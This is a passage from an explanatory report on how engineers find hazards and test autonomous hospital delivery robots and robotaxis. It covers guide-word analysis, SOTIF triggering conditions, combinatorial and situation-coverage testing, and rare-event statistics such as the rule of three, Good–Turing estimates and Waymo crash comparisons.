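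Nobody compared ESHA with four people looking for hazards without guide words, so it is hard to know how much the guide words contributed. Harper and Caleb-Solly reported in 2021 that the method had still been applied only partially or on a small scale. Feedback from later workshops was generally positive, but Harper and Caleb-Solly describe it as anecdotal, and most participants were academic researchers and students with no professional experience of safety assurance.

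### Types of hazard and particular hazards

Each ESHA guide word covers a type of hazard, and the analysts have to supply particular instances from their own knowledge. For example, "animals" covers every animal, but an analyst still has to think of a guide dog and realise that the robot might separate it from its owner.

Dogramadzi and colleagues argued that the main categories were logically complete, since everything is either background or an object, and every object has some shape. But guide words are useful when they bring the right instances to mind, which completeness does not ensure. For example, the guide words "things that move" and "things that don't" would also cover everything, yet would help almost nobody. The team concedes that its choice of categories is arbitrary, though guided by an understanding of the problem.

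By 2021 Harper and Caleb-Solly had concluded that there was no objective proof that the guide words were complete. They proposed rebuilding them on a formal ontology, a logically organised account of the kinds of thing that exist. They expected to complete its most abstract layer, but thought gaps would appear once they applied it to real places. For example, roads consist of junctions, straight sections and bends, but these may combine in endless ways. The ontology would at least let analysts see where their analysis was incomplete, which Harper and Caleb-Solly describe as turning "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns".

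The amount of manual work also limits ESHA. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect it to suit fairly simple robots that do a few tasks in predictable surroundings. As the tasks and settings multiply, so do the interactions, until identifying them all by hand becomes impractical. The team thinks more sophisticated robots will have to recognise new features and work out safe responses while running. ESHA is probably practical for a delivery robot in one well-surveyed hospital but not for a robotaxi service in 15 cities, although it could still help with a single route.

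### Triggering conditions for cars

Carmakers often start instead with the limits of the machine. A self-driving car can be dangerous even when no part has failed. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise because the specification is insufficient or because the car's electronics and software do not perform well enough (ISO, 2022).

In the terms used earlier, an insufficient specification can cause an omission, such as having no plan for fire hoses, and insufficient performance can cause a recognition failure. Either can cause a response failure, because the engineers may specify the wrong response or the car may carry out the right one badly.

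A triggering condition makes a machine behave dangerously even though none of its parts is broken. Suppose an analyst wants to know when a robotaxi might run a red light. The standard uses a "Sense-Plan-Act" model, so the analyst can look for weaknesses in each stage. In the sensing stage, the car uses cameras to read the signal's colour, and cameras work poorly in glare. The analyst then looks for things that could cause glare when the car needs to read the colour, such as a low sun directly behind the signal.

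The condition now has to be precise enough to test. If the signal is 5 m above the road, the camera is 2 m above it and the car is 30 m away, the signal appears arctan(3/30), or about 6°, above the horizontal. At San Francisco's latitude near an equinox, the sun reaches that angle about half an hour after sunrise, slightly south of due east. The triggering condition is a car heading roughly east towards a red signal at that time on a clear morning in late March or September. The hazard is that the car enters the junction while the cross traffic has a green light.

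Engineers can test this condition in simulation or on the road. They can also choose remedies, which ISO groups into categories that include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over authority. The company could add a camera that copes better with glare, or keep the cars off certain streets at that hour. Handing over authority is less promising, because a remote assistant using the same camera would see the same glare and may also be unable to read the signal.

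Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are safe. Once the analyst has written down the low sun, it is a known hazardous scenario and belongs in Area 2. If the engineers deal with it successfully, it moves to Area 1, which contains known safe scenarios. Area 4 contains scenarios that nobody has considered but that the car would handle safely. Area 3 contains the unknown hazardous scenarios, which matter most here.

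According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a company has to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. An analysis like the one above moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, but it does not measure how many remain in Area 3. According to ISO, a second edition of the standard was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

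The two approaches can work together because each may find conditions that the other misses. An analyst who starts from the weaknesses of cameras will find glare but may never think of a police horse, which a survey of the street may reveal. Harper and Caleb-Solly were already applying ESHA to the ODD of a driverless road vehicle, to produce test scenarios from a systematic review of its route.

### Errors of coordination

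STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is designed to anticipate accidents in which every component works but they interact badly. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, that issue instructions and receive feedback. They look for unsafe control actions, such as an instruction given at the wrong time, not given when needed, or continued for too long. Then they look for causes, such as unclear feedback or a mistaken belief about what the machine is doing, and write requirements to prevent them.

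Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA on a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during a mammogram, because staff cannot hold the patient during exposure to radiation. With SHARD, the team found problems such as wrong settings, late fault detection and movements that start before the system has confirmed the patient's posture. With STPA, it found human errors, such as a radiographer triggering the X-ray before checking that the patient was stable, or a patient moving before the arms had returned to a safe position. The team then added requirements such as a period for the patient to settle after each change of posture.

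The two methods found different hazards partly because the team used STPA only for human actions and did not repeat the technical faults it had found with SHARD. Stefanakos and colleagues cite an earlier study of a robot that helps people get dressed. That study listed 105 hazards from robot errors using SHARD and 41 from user errors using STPA. Because the two methods covered different kinds of error, these counts do not show which is better. Both analyses followed the planned dressing sequence, and neither covered injuries to pets or relatives who came near the robot.

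*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* states that no single technique finds every hazard and that nobody can formally prove a set of guide words is sufficient. It still describes its own set as sufficient for all the major hazards, based on three projects. It also reports that different guide words led to the same hazards, which is only mildly reassuring because the analysts applied every guide word to the same diagrams. If the diagrams left out a visitor, all the results could easily leave out the visitor too. A better test would have several teams analyze the same corridor, each with a different method, and compare their lists of hazards.

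### Imagining a harder setting

Marron and colleagues suggest less formal ways to explore the conditions a machine might meet. Developers can read documents, study existing systems and brainstorm with experts. They can also study famous failures of similar machines, or challenge colleagues to make the machine fail.

Developers can also imagine the machine in a more difficult setting. For a car meant for a quiet modern suburb, Marron and colleagues suggest a narrow alley in a medieval town packed with tourists, and for a hospital robot, a factory floor. The developers then consider which of the new difficulties could also arise in the original setting. On a factory floor, for instance, a forklift may carry a load that sticks out above the height of the robot's laser scanner. In a hospital, the top of an overbed table sticks out in much the same way.

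Developers can simulate the machine and its surroundings and look for unexpected behaviour that suggests a weakness. They can also look for real-world variation that the simulation leaves out. If all the simulated pedestrians behave alike, for example, developers should ask how the car would respond to a street juggler or a drunken brawl outside a bar, even if the simulator cannot reproduce either.

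The most unusual suggestion is to imagine drafting a legal contract for the machine's behaviour, using terms broad enough to cover situations that nobody foresaw. A clause such as "The robot shall not obstruct anyone responding to an emergency" would cover a cardiac arrest, a fire and a search for a missing patient. An engineer would still need to work out how the robot could tell that someone was responding to an emergency. Marron and colleagues present these techniques only briefly and report no trials of them, but most take little effort to try.

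### The same guide words in two emergencies

Suppose a patient's heart stops in a room off a hospital corridor while a delivery robot is on its way to the ward. Elsewhere, a lorry has crashed at a junction. The traffic lights still work, but two police officers are waving vehicles around the wreck. The table below applies ESHA's guide words to both places, with invented entries.

| Guide word | Corridor during the resuscitation | Junction with police directing traffic |
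|---|---|---|
| Areas | Recess where a robot could wait | Lane closed by the police |
| Surfaces | Vinyl floor, wet from a burst drip bag | Tarmac covered in diesel |
| Fixed features | Fire doors, lift doorway | Traffic lights, kerbs |
| Ambient conditions | Alarm noise, radio interference | Sirens, flashing blue lights, smoke |
| Points | Call light above a door | Officer's torch, road flare |
| Lines | Power cable, drip tubing | Police tape, fire hose |
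| Surfaces of objects | Privacy screen, dropped sheet | Fallen road sign |
| Immovable volumes | Reception desk | Wrecked lorry |
| Movable volumes | Beds and chairs pushed aside | Traffic cones |
| Volumes already moving | Trolley with its brake off | Loose wheel |
| Automatic machines | Fire doors that close themselves | Car-park barrier |
| Other robots | A second delivery robot | A second robotaxi |
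| Animals | Visiting therapy dog | Police horse |
| People | Resuscitation team, relatives, patients in doorways | Officers, stranded drivers, people filming |

The fire hose had no obvious place in the ODD tree, but an analyst who asks what long, thin things might lie across the road has a fair chance of thinking of it. The guide words also lead the analyst to the police horse and the trolley with its brake off, which are unrelated to carrying passengers or medicines.

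The analyst still has to work out each interaction. A delivery robot normally stops when it meets people, but if it stops in the middle of this corridor, it blocks the resuscitation team. One safety measure would be to mark recesses on the robot's map and send it to the nearest one when the switchboard receives the call. At the junction, a robotaxi might avoid the officer as it would any pedestrian but still obey the green light. It could then drive into traffic that the officer had just waved forward.

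Some conditions do not appear in the table because the guide words refer to things that are present. For example, none of them leads naturally to the possibility that no nurse is free to unlock the robot's drawer during the resuscitation. The TUGs at Mercy Hospital Jefferson wait up to ten minutes for someone to come, so a similar robot could spend much of the emergency parked at the ward entrance.

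The guide words do not separate people by authority either. Before the police arrived, a passing driver in a high-visibility jacket might have started directing traffic. The driver and the officers all come under "people", so the analyst needs other knowledge to decide whom the car should obey. Harper and Caleb-Solly propose adding boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road. That might prompt an analyst to consider an officer sending cars down the wrong side of the road.

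Changes over time are also easy to miss. When the officers leave, the traffic lights apply again, and a car still waiting for a wave blocks the junction. An analyst using SHARD's guide word "late" or STPA would be more likely to notice this. With STPA, the analyst would also ask what feedback the officer receives. A human driver can nod or make eye contact, but an officer facing an empty driver's seat gets no such sign that the car has understood. The officer may wave harder, walk towards the car or give up and direct everyone else around it. The analyst would have to ask a traffic officer to find out which.

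## Testing combinations and estimating what has not been seen

A hazard analysis produces short descriptions, such as "a police officer waves the robotaxi through a red light". To test one, engineers have to decide how far away the officer is, how fast the car is going, whether it is raining and much else. Each decision multiplies the number of possible tests. Engineers can run only a tiny fraction of them, so they need a way to choose which ones. Once the machine is in service, they also need a way to estimate from its records how much they still haven't seen.

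### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario turns the words into measurable quantities and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, so a simulator or a test driver can carry it out. It becomes a test case once engineers specify how the machine should behave.

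In their example, a car follows a lorry in the right-hand lane of a motorway bend. The logical version gives ranges for the lane width, the bend's radius and each vehicle's position, and defines "follows" as the lorry being further along the lane than the car. A realistic version would need many more quantities, such as the lorry's size and weight. The table below applies the three levels to a robotaxi and a hospital robot, using invented figures.

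| Level | Robotaxi | Hospital delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | In light rain, a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van | The robot leaves a lift as a patient with a drip stand steps in |
| Logical | Car 20–50 km/h; cyclist 5–25 km/h; distance 10–60 m; rain 0.1–2.5 mm/h | Robot 0.2–0.7 m/s; patient 0.2–1.2 m/s; gap 0.3–2 m; lift door 0.9–1.4 m wide |
| Concrete | 40 km/h; 12 km/h; 20 m; 1 mm/h | 0.5 m/s; 0.4 m/s; 0.8 m; 1.1 m |

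The term "concrete scenario" can still be ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix attributes from scenarios that fix trajectories. If a test fixes a simulated cyclist's whole path in advance, the cyclist will not swerve when the car brakes, even though a real cyclist might.

### Testing every pair

Each range contains infinitely many values, so engineers pick a few representative ones. If they describe a robotaxi's surroundings with 20 attributes and pick five values for each, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A simulator running one test per second would need three million years to test them all. Some combinations are impossible, such as snow on a hot day, but removing nine-tenths of them would still leave 300,000 years of testing.

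Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Suppose a hospital corridor may or may not have a parked bed, a wet floor, visitors and a Wi-Fi failure. These four conditions make 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair. One test has none of the conditions, and the other four each have three, with a different one missing each time. For the bed and the wet floor, one test has neither, one has only the bed, one has only the wet floor, and two have both. Five is the smallest number that works, according to a page on these test sets from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

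The saving is far greater for the robotaxi. Its 20 attributes make 190 pairs of attributes, each with 25 pairs of values, or 4,750 pairs of values. One test covers 190 of them. Mathematicians don't know the exact minimum number of tests, but it lies between 29 and 50. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) puts the minimum for seven attributes at 29, and 20 attributes need at least as many.

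The upper figure comes from a construction in Colbourn (2004), *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*. For six attributes with five values each, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. To handle up to 36 attributes, the engineer arranges them in a six-by-six grid and runs two batches of 25 tests. In each test of the first batch, all the attributes in a column take the same value, so the batch covers every pair of attributes from different columns. In each test of the second batch, all the attributes in a row take the same value, which covers the pairs within each column.

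Running 50 tests instead of 95 trillion must miss some faults, but Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, justify the method with data on what triggers software failures. In one NASA application, 67% of failures depended on only one value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. No failure in any application they cite depended on more than six. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more, and consider it insufficient for critical software.

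Pairwise testing is likely to miss failures like the red light hidden by a low sun, which requires a clear sky, an early hour, a date near an equinox, an eastbound street and a red signal. If each of these five attributes has five values, there are 3,125 combinations, and 50 tests can cover at most 50 of them, or 1.6%. The tests will pair the early hour with the eastbound street, and the clear sky with the red signal, but they will probably never combine all five conditions.

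Engineers can test larger groups of values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, and calls the result "effectively exhaustive" if no failure depends on a larger combination. If each attribute has five possible values, covering all combinations of four takes at least 625 tests, and covering all combinations of six takes at least 15,625. Running that many tests is more practical in simulation than on the road.

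It is less certain how well the rule applies to a self-driving car. The software in Kuhn and colleagues' examples fails when values cross thresholds in the code, such as when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A neural network that recognises cyclists has no such list of thresholds, and its errors may depend on image details that none of the 20 attributes describes.

### Ticking off situations

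Engineers also need to judge whether the tests they have run were varied enough. Traditional measures count how much of the software the tests have used. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, tests in all three satisfy such a measure even if the software was not designed to handle snow. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose instead measuring how varied the surroundings were in the tests.

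Their example starts with junctions where roads may arrive from the north, south, east or west. Each road is either there or not, and there must be at least one, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes. The tests also include cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians, which makes 15 × 4 = 60 combinations of junction shape and road user to test. Under the stricter version of the rule, the combination of a lorry and a crossroads counts as tested only if the self-driving car meets the lorry at the crossroads and has to act to avoid it.

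Suppose the car's software ignores the extra time and space that a lorry needs to turn. To tick the "lorry at a crossroads" box, engineers must run a test that might reveal this fault, but a test in which the lorry drives straight on would tick the same box. Alexander and colleagues admit that a team could tick all 60 boxes without exposing the fault. A team that puts two situations in the same box assumes that the car will behave alike in both, or at least fail alike, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. They say that a team needs a theory to justify its choice of boxes, and that nobody should rely on situation coverage alone.

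Experiments so far have given the method little support. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared it with randomly generated tests, using a car with deliberately planted faults, and found a very slight advantage for coverage. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, used a simulated T-junction and a program that favoured test conditions it had used less often. An earlier study with the same program had found random tests better at revealing faults. Proma and Alexander suspected that the faults in that study had been too easy to find, so they planted subtler ones. For example, the car normally ignored another vehicle unless it was at least 70% sure of the detection. The earlier study had raised that threshold to 95%, and Proma and Alexander raised it only to 80%. Random tests again revealed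 more failures than the program's tests did.

These were small studies of one junction with one other car. A detector whose confidence threshold is too high can fail in many kinds of weather, so random tests find the fault easily. Coverage should help most with faults confined to one or two rarely generated boxes, but the planted faults were not like that. The total number of failures is also a crude score. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) warns that a larger total can come from seeing the same behaviour repeatedly.

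High coverage does not prove that testing is realistic. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), agents that acted at random scored well on situation coverage because they behaved differently in every run.

Proma and Alexander give an example that is relevant to hospitals. Two people are carrying a large sheet of glass along a hallway as a courier robot approaches. The robot detects both people but mistakes the glass for a gap and tries to drive between them. A team will miss this case if it checks "people" and "glass doors" separately. It might find the case if it has to consider each object in each possible relation to the people, provided its list of relations includes "carrying".

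### Giving each condition its frequency

Pairwise testing and situation coverage are designed to find failures, and they deliberately test rare conditions more often than those conditions occur in service. The share of tests a machine passes is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail at work.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a program that tells cats from dogs to illustrate how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers got a different figure because neither used a realistic mix of animals.

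Wiesbrock's remedy is a probabilistic ODD. Engineers divide the ODD into classes, as in the taxonomies described earlier, and give each class a probability of occurring in service. They then draw test cases at random according to those probabilities. They can also reuse old tests by giving more weight to results from classes that were tested too little.

The probabilities are hard to obtain because a table for every combination of weather, road and traffic would be impossible to maintain. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers state how often each value occurs on its own and how attributes affect each other, such as rain reducing the number of pedestrians. Software then calculates probabilities for the combinations. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on driverless trains, which have simpler surroundings than cars. In the experiments, even rough probabilities gave significantly better results than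 combinatorial testing.

Random sampling needs many tests when failures are rare. If *p* is the failure rate and the engineers want to know it to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, they need about

n = (1.96 / d)² × p

tests. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, measured to within half that amount, this comes to about 154,000.

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the machine works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. A system that misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million would roughly meet that target on average if the two groups were equally common. Engineers therefore have to check that the system meets the target for each group separately. A hospital would need to do the same for people in wheelchairs, whom a robot meets less often than people on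 foot.

The probabilities may be wrong, and the errors matter most for rare conditions. Alexander and colleagues suggest a wide margin. If the target is one failure in a million, for instance, engineers might ignore a situation only when they estimate its probability at one in 100 million or less. A condition that nobody has listed gets no probability, so the sampling never produces it.

### Generating rare scenarios

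Companies can now generate footage of a rare event instead of waiting to film one. In 2025 Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced GAIA-2, a model that generates driving video from several camera positions to match a chosen road, weather and traffic. In February 2026 Waymo announced a model that generates matching camera and lidar data, with examples that included a tornado and an elephant. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) reviews ways to find and create "corner cases", also called edge cases. These are situations that a machine handles badly because its design or training data did not cover them well. Older approaches include search algorithms that keep adjusting a scenario until the car handles it badly.

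Generated scenes are most useful for finding recognition failures. Engineers who know about fire hoses can generate thousands of scenes containing them, wet and dry, by day and by night, and see which hoses the car misses. Generated scenes help less with omissions, because somebody usually has to think of an object and request it. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same criticism of simulation in general, saying that it "only tests things you have thought of". A generative model could produce scenes without specific requests, but if it reproduces the mixture in its training data, rare things will be rare in its output too. The scenes also have to be physically accurate. A generated tornado that looks convincing on camera but returns the wrong lidar signal tests the car on data that no real tornado would produce.

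### What a clean record shows

Once a machine is in service, its record includes conditions that nobody thought to test. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of event, such as a fatal crash. If such events happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

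e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

The rule of three states that after *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. A fleet that has driven three million miles with no events can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than about one event per million miles.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to fatal crashes. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles, or 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death to show that it was no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

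Waymo's driverless cars have very probably passed Kalra and Paddock's figure already. The company gave its total as nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. If each of the 4,000 cars it had in October drives 200 miles a day, the fleet covers another 275 million miles in about 11 months.

The rule of three applies only if there have been no events. After one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The software also changes while the fleet accumulates those miles, so the old miles count as evidence for a new version only if the company can show that the update made nothing worse. Less serious crashes are far more common, so their rates are easier to compare between robotaxis and human drivers.

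### Two lists of surprises

A low rate of trouble does not show how many kinds of trouble remain. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

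After a billion miles, both companies have logged about 1,000 surprises. The first has seen each kind of surprise about ten times and may have fixed them all. The second has seen only about 1% of the kinds its cars could meet, so fixing every problem it has seen would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

The second car has a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises, in which very many kinds of event are each rare but together common enough to matter. The company would need to drive about 300 billion miles to see 95% of the surprises on that car's list. This would take about 200 years even with the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, if each drove 200 miles a day. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and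 then fixing it. It suggests generalising from the surprises already seen to wider classes, and designing cars to detect when something unfamiliar is happening.

Koopman put a question mark beside the heavy tail on the slide because nobody had shown which list real roads resemble, but a company can use its own log to find out.

### Estimating the unseen from the log

The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The company counts the surprises in its log (*N*) and the kinds of surprise that appear exactly once (*n*₁). The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as *n*₁/*N*.

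This works because each entry in the log can be compared with all the others. If its kind appears only once, the entry would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. The share of entries for which this is true is *n*₁/*N*.

The expected counts for Koopman's two cars after a billion miles are as follows.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in the log | 1,000 | 1,000 |
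| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

The two companies have equally long logs and the same rate of surprises, but the first can expect almost every future surprise to be familiar, while the second can expect 99 out of 100 to be new.

Surprises on real roads probably come from both a short list of kinds and a very long one. If each list produced half of the surprises, about half of the entries in the log would be of kinds seen only once, and the estimate would be about 0.5. Fixing everything in the log would then roughly halve the rate of surprises, and further driving would reduce it very slowly.

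The estimate assumes that operating conditions don't change. If a city introduces a new kind of electric scooter next month, last year's log will contain no examples of it. A company that expands into a snowy city should also expect more surprises than it would estimate from its Phoenix log.

The estimate also assumes that events are independent. During a power cut, 40 cars may stop at dark traffic lights. If the company logs these as 40 surprises of one kind, *N* rises by 40 but *n*₁ does not rise, so the estimate falls even though the company has learned about only one new condition. Counting the power cut as a single event would avoid this.

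The most troublesome step is deciding which surprises to label as the same kind. If an analyst files fire hoses, mattresses and fallen branches under "object in road", few kinds appear only once and the list looks complete. Recording the colour and position of every hose makes the list look endless, because almost every entry is then the only one of its kind. A sensible rule is to group two surprises together if the same repair would fix both, and to apply that rule to the whole log.

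The estimate also depends on surprises being logged, and a car that drives over a hose without detecting it may record nothing unusual. All surprises count equally in the estimate, regardless of severity. Even if a company's next surprise is 99% likely to be of a kind it has already recorded, the unrecorded kinds could include one that kills someone.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events make self-driving cars harder to both train and test. The events that matter most are so uncommon that most data contain little information about them. This problem adds to the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in combinations as the number of attributes increases.

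At each step in training a neural network, the software averages over a sample of examples to estimate how to adjust the network. Nearly every example from an ordinary drive is uneventful and adds little except noise. Liu and Feng show that if only a share ρ of the examples carries useful information, then, under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate made from those examples alone. If one example in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times greater, and the software needs about a million times as much data for the same precision.

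Training only on crashes would not solve this, because the network also needs to learn from near misses, in which the car did the right thing. Engineers must therefore decide which moments of which drives are informative, a choice Liu and Feng describe as an open problem.

Accelerated testing is the main response to the curse of rarity. One version, importance sampling, makes rare situations happen more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a lorry brakes sharply just in front of the robotaxi once in 100,000 trips. Engineers make this happen in one simulated trip out of ten, which is 10,000 times its real rate, so they count each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 30 crashes, the estimated rate is 30 / 10,000 / 1,000, or three crashes per million trips. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would expect one crash in about 333,000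 trips.

Another version, importance splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. Suppose one run in 100 brings the car within ten metres of a cyclist, one in 100 of those brings it within two metres, and one in 100 of those ends in contact. Engineers copy the runs that reach each stage and continue the copies from there. This lets them estimate a probability of one in a million from thousands of runs instead of many millions.

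*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a recent procedure based on importance sampling. Engineers fit a statistical model to completed tests to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and use it to choose new tests near that boundary. They then draw some tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, in case the estimated boundary is wrong. Finally, they weight the results and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a small drone, the method gave more stable estimates and tighter bounds than ordinary sampling.

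The correction requires knowing how often the dangerous situation occurs in real life. If lorries actually brake like this once in 10,000 trips, the crash estimate above is ten times too low. DNV also says the simulator must represent the real machine well enough. Liu and Feng write that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, which is why most earlier applications were limited to simple scenarios.

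### The same sums for a hospital fleet

Moxi robots had made 1.25 million deliveries by January 2026. If none of those deliveries caused a serious injury, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.4 serious injuries per million deliveries, or one in about 417,000. That would be useful evidence about the whole fleet, although it combines data from more than 25 buildings and several years of software.

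A single hospital learns much less from its own record. The six TUGs at Mercy Hospital Jefferson drive a total of 5,500 miles a year, so they would need 50,000 years to drive 275 million miles. Hospital carts don't need to meet a standard based on road deaths, but a year without injuries still only gives an upper bound of three injuries a year, however many deliveries the robots make. To lower that bound to one injury every ten years, the hospital would need 30 years without injuries.

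Good–Turing also works poorly with a short log. If staff record 50 occasions in a year when a robot needed help, and seven of the causes appear only once, the estimated chance that the next cause will be new is 7/50, or 14%. With so few entries, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Nurses who push a stuck robot aside may not record it, which makes the log even less reliable.

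Combining the logs of many hospitals would give better estimates for things they share, such as parked beds and drip stands. It would help less with features found in only one building, such as a sloping corridor between two wings. The robot's maker is best placed to do this because it monitors machines at many sites.

Hospitals can partly make up for their short records by staging tests. A corridor with ten attributes and three values for each has 59,049 possible combinations, but Colbourn's construction covers every pair of values from different attributes in 18 tests. If each test takes 20 minutes, staff could run all 18 in six hours in the corridor itself, with real beds and doors.

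Hospitals also know how often some rare events happen. For example, the switchboard records every resuscitation call. Suppose one delivery in 2,000 coincides with a call on the robot's route, and the robot blocks the team in one of 20 staged drills. The rough estimate is then one blockage per 40,000 deliveries. Without the drills, a hospital that makes 10,000 deliveries a year would wait about four years, on average, to see its first blockage, and it would happen during a real emergency.

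## What goes wrong with self-driving cars

Robotaxis have driven far enough for public records to show which operating conditions give them trouble. The most frequent problem, the most harmful one, and the one that most often makes regulators act are all different.

The most frequent events are minor collisions, and in many of them another driver rear-ends a robotaxi that has slowed or stopped. The most harmful are the few in which a self-driving car hits a person. In 2025 and 2026, American regulators acted most visibly in response to self-driving cars that drove into closed lanes or past stopped school buses, nearly always without hitting anything.

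Ordinary collisions are worth separating from failures to cope with an operating condition. In an ordinary collision, the normal rules of driving applied and somebody misjudged a gap or a speed. A car fails to cope when something in the surroundings, such as a row of cones or an officer's raised hand, changes what the car should do and the car does not adapt, even if no collision results.

Some events are hard to classify. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. If so, this was an ordinary collision that the car handled well. But there were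 other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and a careful driver might have slowed to a crawl before any child ran out. Two federal agencies are investigating. If they conclude that the car should have been driving more slowly because of the school drop-off, the crash counts as a failure to cope.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In its latest comparison, from September 2026, Waymo puts its cars' rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Researchers make such comparisons by dividing the number of crashes above some level of severity by the miles driven, then comparing the result with the rate for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities.

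Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage reduction can be less exact than it looks. Suppose robotaxis had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, a reduction of 95%. A fleet whose true average was anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 crashes over that distance could plausibly have had two, so the real reduction might be as large as 99% or as small as 82%, which would still be a large improvement.

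Most of the published evidence comes from Waymo or people working with it. In 2025, Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims are a useful check because people have a financial reason to file them, whereas many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police.

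In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida, working independently of the companies, compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated or driver-assistance systems with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but their odds were about five times as high as those of ordinary cars at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The data mixed several companies and included some old test vehicles. The researchers also had no mileage for each condition, so they compared crashes with other crashes. Their result is a better guide to when automated cars had trouble a few years ago than to how safe a Waymo car is today.

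Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against NHTSA's published reports, but they depend on the company for the mileage. I doubt any dispute over benchmarks would erase a gap this large.

 

A crash rate also leaves out most of what has worried regulators. In 2026 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Such entries can endanger road crews even if the cars crash far less often than human drivers, but these aren't in the crash count because nobody reported a collision.

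### The conditions that recur

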